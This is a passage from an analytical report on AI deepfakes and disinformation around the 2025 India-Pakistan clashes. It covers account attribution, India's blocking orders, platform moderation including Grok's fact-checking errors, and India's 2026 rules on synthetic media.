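OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Falsely Attribute Statements to Donald Trump on India-Pakistan Issues* (2025) records a video from September, four months after the clashes, that attributes invented remarks to Trump about Indian jets that Pakistan had shot down.

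In December 2025 NewsMeter reviewed 32 false claims made after Operation Sindoor began and found that 26 used altered videos of real events. Alam's *Pakistan-linked social media handles target Indian institutions with warfare propaganda in 2025* argues that such fakes are harder to spot than wholly generated ones. The people making these fakes also had more recordings to alter. Pamposh Raina, head of the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, told BOOM that Indian commanders had given more speeches and interviews since the operation, and that her team came to expect a manipulated version whenever a commander spoke.

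### Who runs the accounts

BOOM's investigation *How AI-Driven Deepfakes Are Fueling Disinformation Against India On X* (Rebelo, Alphonso and Chowdhury, 1 December 2025) identified a cluster of accounts that posted deepfakes, invented quotes and forged letters. The Whistle Blower and Abubakar Qassam were among the main accounts. In November, hours after an Indian Tejas fighter crashed at the Dubai Air Show, a fake circulated in which India's air chief criticised the government over the aircraft. By the time the investigation appeared, BOOM had published more than 30 fact-checks of synthetic media since the Pahalgam attack.

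The evidence about location comes mainly from X, which had just begun to show where accounts were based. BOOM found that X showed the accounts as based in Pakistan, including some with Indian names, flags and slogans. DFRAC, another fact-checking organisation, described at least seven accounts that spread false claims and propaganda about India. Some of them gave India as their location, but X's data indicated that they were in Pakistan.

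This location data is imperfect. NewsMeter listed 13 accounts that had spread AI fakes, and only five were shown as being in Pakistan. The Whistle Blower and Qassam first appeared under South Asia and later under the United States. X warns that a VPN, which routes a user's connection through another place, can change the location shown. Qassam's account was also connected to Pakistan's App Store, which is better evidence because a VPN alone would not normally change it. Many of the accounts probably operate from Pakistan, but the location shown for any one of them may be wrong.

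Rebelo and colleagues cite synchronised activity, fast reposting by seemingly unconnected accounts, and false Indian identities as evidence of coordination. Several central accounts also deleted their posts from time to time. The pattern is suspicious, but the investigation does not include posting times or a map of the network that would let others test the claim. People who share a cause can repost one another quickly without a common organiser. BOOM notes that X has made its monitoring tools harder for researchers to use.

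None of this shows that the Pakistani state directs the accounts, and Rebelo and colleagues write that it is "not clear who is behind this campaign". Some accounts praised Pakistan's army and the PML-N, the prime minister's party, but supporters do that without instructions. The Quint's *How Pakistan-Linked Accounts Are Running a Disinformation Campaign Against India* examined 16 false claims from a two-month period and refers to "state and non-state" users. Its closest evidence of a state link is an Instagram profile picture that mentions ISPR, and anyone could have added that. Payment records, internal messages or shared login data would be much stronger evidence.

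### The pattern in 2026

Named organisations continued to document fakes of Indian officials through 2026:

- On 6 May, PIB Fact Check corrected a video of Defence Secretary Rajesh Kumar Singh saying that Pakistan had jammed India's systems a year earlier. News On AIR's *Govt debunks digitally altered video claiming Pakistan jammed India's systems last year* (2026) carried the correction.
- Later that month, BOOM exposed a video in which Jaishankar said that Pakistan's retaliation had caught India off guard. The interview dated from May 2024, a year before the operation, as Alphonso (2026), in *Videos Of Jaishankar And Army General Pushing Pro-Pak Claims Are Deepfakes*, pointed out.
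- In July, a fake showed General N.S. Raja Subramani, the new chief of defence staff, claiming that 30,000 soldiers had resigned over the treatment of student protesters. Prokerala's *Jantar Mantar protests* (2026) quotes PIB Fact Check, which blamed "Pakistani propaganda accounts".
- In early November, a deepfake had a retired general, Manoj Kumar Katiyar, warning of a military flashpoint in Arunachal Pradesh, according to Anika K (2026), in *No, Former Lt Gen Manoj Kumar Didn't Issue Warning About Arunachal Pradesh*.
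- Days later, Defence Minister Rajnath Singh appeared to tell soldiers that their morale was "very low". He had actually been giving them Diwali greetings in Sikkim on 8 November. Anika K (2026), in *Video of Rajnath Singh Talking About 'Low Morale' in Indian Army*, found the original and got a score of 99.4% for AI speech from Hive.

Altered videos also continued to target Pakistani leaders. Soch Fact Check examined one of Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. An audio engineer compared its audio with that of the original, a speech to a convention for overseas Pakistanis. The original contained frequencies up to 16,000 hertz, but the fake stopped at 9,697 hertz and lacked the natural overtones of a human voice. Compression can also remove high frequencies, so the missing overtones are the more useful sign of manipulation. In August 2026, Soch Fact Check exposed an altered speech in which Defence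 Minister Khawaja Asif praised India's progress.

In July 2026, unnamed Indian officials told the news agency IANS that accounts backed by Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's main spy agency, had spread propaganda during Operation Sindoor. They also said they had found nearly 20 videos of soldiers criticising the government during the student protests. IANS's *Deepfake Threat* (2026) calls these videos fabricated, but investigators were still struggling to identify the people in them, which makes it hard to establish that the videos are deepfakes. The officials said that people uploaded such videos, shared them for a few hours and then deleted them to hide the source.

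*ISI's digital jihad* (Nanjappa, 2026) reports that in October an unnamed Intelligence Bureau official linked more than 5,000 new accounts to protests over India's voter lists. The accounts were reportedly created in Pakistan within two weeks, though investigators believed that both Indian and Pakistani accounts were involved.

On 28 November, Amar Ujala's *हिंदू नामों से दंगा भड़काने की साजिश* (2026) reported that, according to security agencies, more than 100 fake accounts were operating with ISI support. The agencies attributed to these accounts 28 major false claims made between 13 September and 18 November. The claims drew more than 2.8 million views in total, an average of about 100,000 each, which is roughly an eighth of the views on the most-viewed Chaudhry post.

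## Blocking orders, platform moderation and later rules

On 8 May 2025, the day the Chaudhry deepfake began to spread, X announced that India had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts. The platforms' own moderation was uneven, and India's rules on AI-generated content came nine months later.

### India's blocking orders

Scroll's *X’s post about India’s request to block 8,000 accounts ‘withheld’* quotes X as saying that it faced "significant fines" and its local employees could go to prison if it refused. X said that in most cases the government had not told it which posts broke Indian law, and that for many accounts it had received no evidence or justification. It called blocking whole accounts censorship because this also blocks future posts. X complied but hid the accounts only in India, and said it wanted to keep the platform available there.

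Section 69A of the Information Technology Act 2000 allows the central government to order online content blocked on grounds such as national security, defence and public order. Disobeying an order can lead to a fine and up to seven years in prison. X said the law prevented it from publishing the orders and restricted its ability to challenge them, so it encouraged the affected users to go to court themselves, although they could not read the orders.

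On 9 May, users in India who opened X's Global Government Affairs account, where the company had posted its statement, saw a notice that X had withheld the account "in response to a legal demand". Storyboard18's *X’s Global Affairs account withheld in India after request to block 8,000* (2025) reproduces the notice; Scroll reported only that the post was unavailable. X later restored the account, according to SabrangIndia.

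On 28 April, before the fighting began, the Indian government banned 16 Pakistani YouTube channels, including those of Dawn News, Samaa TV and Geo News, accusing them of spreading misinformation and content that could stir up communal tension. It also had platforms block the accounts of former prime minister Imran Khan and the singer Abida Parveen. *Kashmir crisis sparks press crackdown in India* (Krishnan, 2025) reports that the accounts of the Pakistani journalists Hamid Mir and Najam Sethi were also blocked. X withheld the accounts of three India-based outlets that cover Muslim and Kashmiri affairs, Maktoob Media, The Kashmiriyat and Free Press Kashmir. Instagram blocked Muslim, a US-based news account with about 6.7 million followers. Global Voices reported that India also asked YouTube to block four Bangladeshi television channels.

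The broadcasting ministry also advised streaming services and social media platforms to drop films, songs and podcasts of Pakistani origin, according to The Week's *Multiple social media URLs accounts blocked for working against national interest* (2025).

The Wire's entire website was blocked on 9 May. The outlet said the electronics and IT ministry had ordered the block, and its founder, Siddharth Varadarajan, called it a clear violation of press freedom. Access returned once The Wire took down its article on Pakistan's claim to have shot down a jet.

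### The blocking of Reuters in July

From the evening of 5 July to 7 July 2025, X users in India could not see the accounts of Reuters, the Turkish broadcaster TRT World and the Chinese newspaper Global Times. X said the government had ordered it on 3 July to block 2,355 accounts within one hour, again under Section 69A. The government denied giving any such order. An official at the electronics and IT ministry said the block was a mistaken, delayed response to the May orders, and that the ministry had written to X for an explanation. Both versions appear in JURIST's *Press freedom group urges transparency after India allegedly blocks global news outlets*.

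X's version is more specific than the official's, since it includes a date, a number of accounts and a deadline. Publishing the order, if there was one, would settle the matter. If the July block was a late effect of the May orders, as the official said, then the May list included Reuters, whose report on Indian aircraft losses appeared on 8 May. There is no evidence that Reuters was listed because of this report.

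X has also sued the government, arguing that the government unlawfully expanded its own power to remove content. The Committee to Protect Journalists asked that such orders have clear legal grounds and independent judicial oversight.

### The case for the orders, and whether they targeted deepfakes

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the information and broadcasting minister, defended the orders in parliament on 30 July. He said many of the accounts spreading false and potentially harmful information operated from outside India, according to The Week's *Over 1400 URLs spreading anti-India content blocked during Op Sindoor* (2025). This is the strongest part of the government's case, because Indian police cannot easily question someone who posts from another country, and false reports of attacks did frighten people during the fighting.

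Critics objected mainly to the breadth and secrecy of the orders. Prateek Waghre, a technology policy researcher, told Krishnan that blocking journalists and news sites limits access to reliable reporting and so helps false stories take hold. For example, India had banned the YouTube channel of Geo News, whose reporter later photographed the Rawalpindi stadium intact. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, did not oppose every removal, but wanted orders to target specific content, with published legal reasons and review by an independent body.

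The orders also did little about false claims from Indian sources. At least ten Indian news channels reported an attack on Karachi port that never happened. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Efficacy of Various Media Units* (2025), a written reply to parliament, notes that India's broadcasting code forbids deliberately false content, but the reply names no channel that the government penalised over Operation Sindoor.

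No available evidence shows that the orders targeted deepfakes in particular. In its reply, the ministry says that it had more than 1,400 URLs blocked during the operation. It describes the blocked material as false or misleading "anti-India news content", communally sensitive material mainly from Pakistan-based accounts, and incitement against the armed forces. Deepfakes could fall under the first description, but the reply doesn't mention them.

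A later reply comes closer to linking the blocking to deepfakes. According to IANS's *PIB Fact Check Unit publishes 2,913 fact checks dispelling fake narratives*, it lists deepfakes among the subjects of PIB Fact Check's corrections and then refers to the blocking of more than 1,400 "such URLs". This is weak evidence that the blocked URLs included deepfakes, because "such" follows a sentence about misleading and anti-India narratives in general.

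Unnamed sources also said India was ordering the removal of more than 1,000 pieces of false information a day. The examples in Storyboard18's *Operation Sindoor*, none of which requires AI, are a false report that an air marshal had lost his post, forged police letters, and false claims about cancelled exams and troop deployments.

At 1,000 removals a day, the total would have passed 1,400 within two days, so the official figure must count something narrower. The 8,000 accounts are a third measure, and the government has not explained how the three figures relate. The timing also gives little reason to think the orders focused on deepfakes, since X had received its orders by 8 May, two days before PIB Fact Check corrected the fake apology by India's foreign minister.

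### PIB Fact Check

The government's fact-checking unit deals with false claims about the central government. It asks the relevant ministry or department whether a claim is true, then posts the answer on its social media accounts. During Operation Sindoor it also sent platforms links, "for appropriate action", to posts it had judged false, so its fact-checks could lead to removals.

The unit has continued to debunk fakes about the operation. On 23 April 2026 it identified a deepfake in which an officer of the army's air defence corps appeared to allege losses and government negligence, according to News On AIR's *Government refutes claims of negligence in Operation Sindoor video* (2026). The unit said the officer had made no such remarks and blamed "Pakistan-based propaganda accounts", as it often does.

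The unit's response to fakes that favoured India is less clear. In its reply, the ministry said the unit had "debunked Pakistani propaganda" but mentioned no correction of a pro-India claim. Fact-checkers outside government exposed the Chaudhry deepfake, the image of the ruined Rawalpindi stadium and the Karachi port story. The unit's remit may explain the omission of the deepfake, which showed a Pakistani general and was not directly about an Indian ministry. It explains the omission of the port story less well, because that story concerned an attack by India's navy and a government minister had shared it. These omissions do not prove that the unit stayed silent on all three fakes.

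### Pakistan's response

In May 2025 Pakistan restored access to X after a long ban and praised Pakistani users for countering Indian propaganda, according to Khan and colleagues at the Digital Rights Foundation, who call the restoration arbitrary. It allowed more Pakistanis to challenge false Indian claims on X, including the one about Karachi, but also to spread false claims of their own. Pakistan also banned YouTube channels run from India, South Asian Voices reported, without giving a number.

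There are fewer records of official Pakistani corrections than of Indian ones. The Karachi port authority denied that India had attacked the port. Khan and colleagues note that officials in both countries also rejected the rumour that Pakistan had captured an Indian woman pilot. Pakistani officials did so even though the rumour flattered their side. But a Pakistani government account posted the Arma 3 montage, and the military shared a clip from Gaza as footage of an Indian strike.

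In January 2025, Pakistan's legislators passed amendments to the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act in under fifteen minutes. The changes made spreading "false or fake information" a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, and created an authority that can block unlawful content. Khan and colleagues say that state-affiliated accounts circulated unverified claims of victory during the conflict without triggering the new provisions. They argue that the law in practice threatens Baloch activists, opposition journalists and critics of the army. Consistent with this view, Global Voices reports that a senior official of Pakistan's national identity database was arrested under the older act after criticising the army in a WhatsApp group.

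### Community Notes on X

X leaves much of its fact-checking to users through Community Notes. Users propose short corrections with links, and other users rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who have tended to disagree in past ratings agree that it is helpful. This rule makes it harder for one side to control the notes, but it can delay or prevent a note when the two sides are at war.

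ISD examined how well Community Notes worked between 6 and 11 May. It identified false claims from news reports, official statements and existing notes, then used Brandwatch, a social media monitoring tool, to find the posts about those claims with the most engagement. These posts are prominent cases, not a random sample, so they cannot show what share of false posts received notes. Using existing notes to find some of the claims may also have made the system look better than it was.

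| Post on X | What ISD found |
|---|---|
| The two most viewed posts of the Chaudhry deepfake | No note |
| Original claim that Karachi port was "in ashes" | No note |
| Old photographs of INS Vikrant, shared as evidence of the port attack | No note |
| Philadelphia plane crash, presented as Karachi | Note within 40 minutes |
| Indian jet that crashed in 2021, presented as a new loss | No note |
| Indian jet that crashed in 2024, presented as a new loss | Note within 10 minutes, gone by 27 May |
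| Deepfake of Trump threatening Pakistan | Note in less than 24 hours |
| Pakistani government montage with game footage | Note after more than 20 hours |

The type of fake does not explain these differences, since one photograph of a crashed jet received a note almost at once and a similar one received none. A lack of evidence does not explain the missing notes on the Chaudhry video either. BOOM and NewsMeter had both published detailed corrections that note writers could have linked to by the evening of 9 May.

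ISD suggests that Chaudhry was much less well known than Trump, which made it harder for users and detection tools to reach a firm conclusion. The Trump clip also appeared before the fighting began, when raters may have found it easier to agree. X itself also put a "manipulated media" tag on every identical copy of the Trump clip that ISD found, however small the audience. X could therefore label copies of a known fake in bulk, and its policy already banned synthetic media likely to cause "widespread confusion on public issues". Both leading Chaudhry posts came from verified accounts, and ISD reports no "manipulated media" tag on either.

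ISD recommends that platforms prepare for crises by adding staff who know the region and its languages, watching for viral claims in real time, and cutting off advertising income to accounts known for false content. It also recommends closer coordination with governments. That would be difficult in a conflict like this one, where both governments withheld information and one posted video game footage.

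### Grok as a fact-checker

Users who asked Grok instead of waiting for a note often did no better. ISD found that the chatbot verified some claims only days after they first appeared. In one case Grok replied that "both sides' conflicting narratives make the situation complex", which fairly described the dispute over aircraft losses but did little to help someone who wanted to know whether a particular video was real. South Asian Voices and Uzair Rizvi both report that Grok gave inaccurate answers.

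A language model learns from text collected before an event, so it needs recent, reliable reports to say anything useful about a clip posted an hour ago. Few such reports exist in the first hours, and posts repeating a false caption may greatly outnumber them. A chatbot can still answer fluently, which makes its mistakes harder for users to notice. Nobody has published an error rate for Grok during the conflict, so the reports of its mistakes don't show how often it made them.

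### Meta, YouTube and TikTok

The Digital Rights Foundation's 2026 study gives the widest comparison between platforms. Khan and colleagues checked whether posts that they had collected were still available when they published, more than a year after the fighting:

- On X, all the posts they had documented from April and May 2025 were still up.
- On YouTube, most of the anti-Muslim videos remained, as did sexualised AI-generated images and videos of Indian and Pakistani women.
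- On Facebook and Instagram, much of the harmful material had gone.
- On TikTok, the study contradicts itself. One passage says most of the videos had disappeared, while another says most of the misogynistic content "remained untouched".

The study also found that YouTube and Facebook had left up posts by established Indian news channels that, in the researchers' view, broke the platforms' rules. Posts by individuals were more likely to disappear after someone reported them. The difference matters for the Karachi story, which television channels spread to a large audience.

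The study's collection includes hate speech as well as fakes, and the study gives no removal rate for deepfakes. When a post is missing, either the platform or its owner may have removed it. A post that X withheld in India would still be visible elsewhere, so the result for X does not show what Indian users could see. Khan and colleagues mention that TikTok removed nearly 25 million videos from Pakistan in the first quarter of 2025, but that quarter ended before the Pahalgam attack.

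The researchers had little access to the platforms' moderation decisions. They ask companies to publish reports after a crisis that list removals, labels, account restrictions and government requests. Outsiders could then separate the effects of Indian blocking orders from those of the platforms' own rules. Meta was already changing its rules. In January 2025, it announced plans to replace outside fact-checkers with a user-based system like X's.

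### India's rules on AI-generated content

In October 2025 India published draft rules on "synthetically generated information". The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued the final version on 10 February 2026 as notification G.S.R. 120(E), and it took effect on 20 February. The ministry's *Corrigenda* (2026), an official gazette notice dated 26 February, corrected references to India's criminal statutes.

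The definition covers sound, pictures and video that someone has created or altered by computer so that they appear real and viewers are likely to take them for a real person or event. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, on a government information portal, sets out the main duties:

- Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer before publication, and put a clear, prominent label on synthetic material.
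- Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official.
- They must act within two hours on complaints about nudity, impersonation or morphed images.

The three-hour limit replaced one of 36 hours, and the two-hour limit replaced one of 24, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The three-hour limit applies to flagged unlawful content in general, not just AI material, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. A platform that fails to comply can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post.

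The final rules require only that the label be prominent, dropping the draft's requirement that it cover 10% of the picture, according to Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*. Singh also reports concern that short deadlines will push platforms towards automated removal, which may take down satire and political comment, and that users will have little chance to contest an order before their post is removed.

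The Chaudhry video would clearly meet the definition, but its maker would have had little reason to declare it synthetic, so labelling it would have depended on the platform detecting it. A platform that scanned the picture but not the sound could have missed it. The three-hour deadline starts when the platform receives an order, not when someone uploads the video.

The labelling duty would not cover most of the false material from May 2025. Old footage of Gaza is not synthetic, even if its caption is misleading. The definition might cover video game footage, because it is made by computer and can look like a real event, but Vikaspedia's examples are deepfakes, voice clones and AI-altered images.

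The government has defended the rules in general terms. Vikaspedia lists misinformation, violations of privacy and threats to "national integrity" among the dangers, but does not mention the 2025 conflict. When the minister Jitin Prasada described the rules to parliament in August 2026, he spoke of threats from synthetic audio, video and text. The clashes may have influenced the rules, but these explanations don't show that they did.

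That month, the ministry was also considering a separate rule requiring platforms to follow its advisories, guidelines and codes of practice or risk legal action, according to an official quoted in Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).
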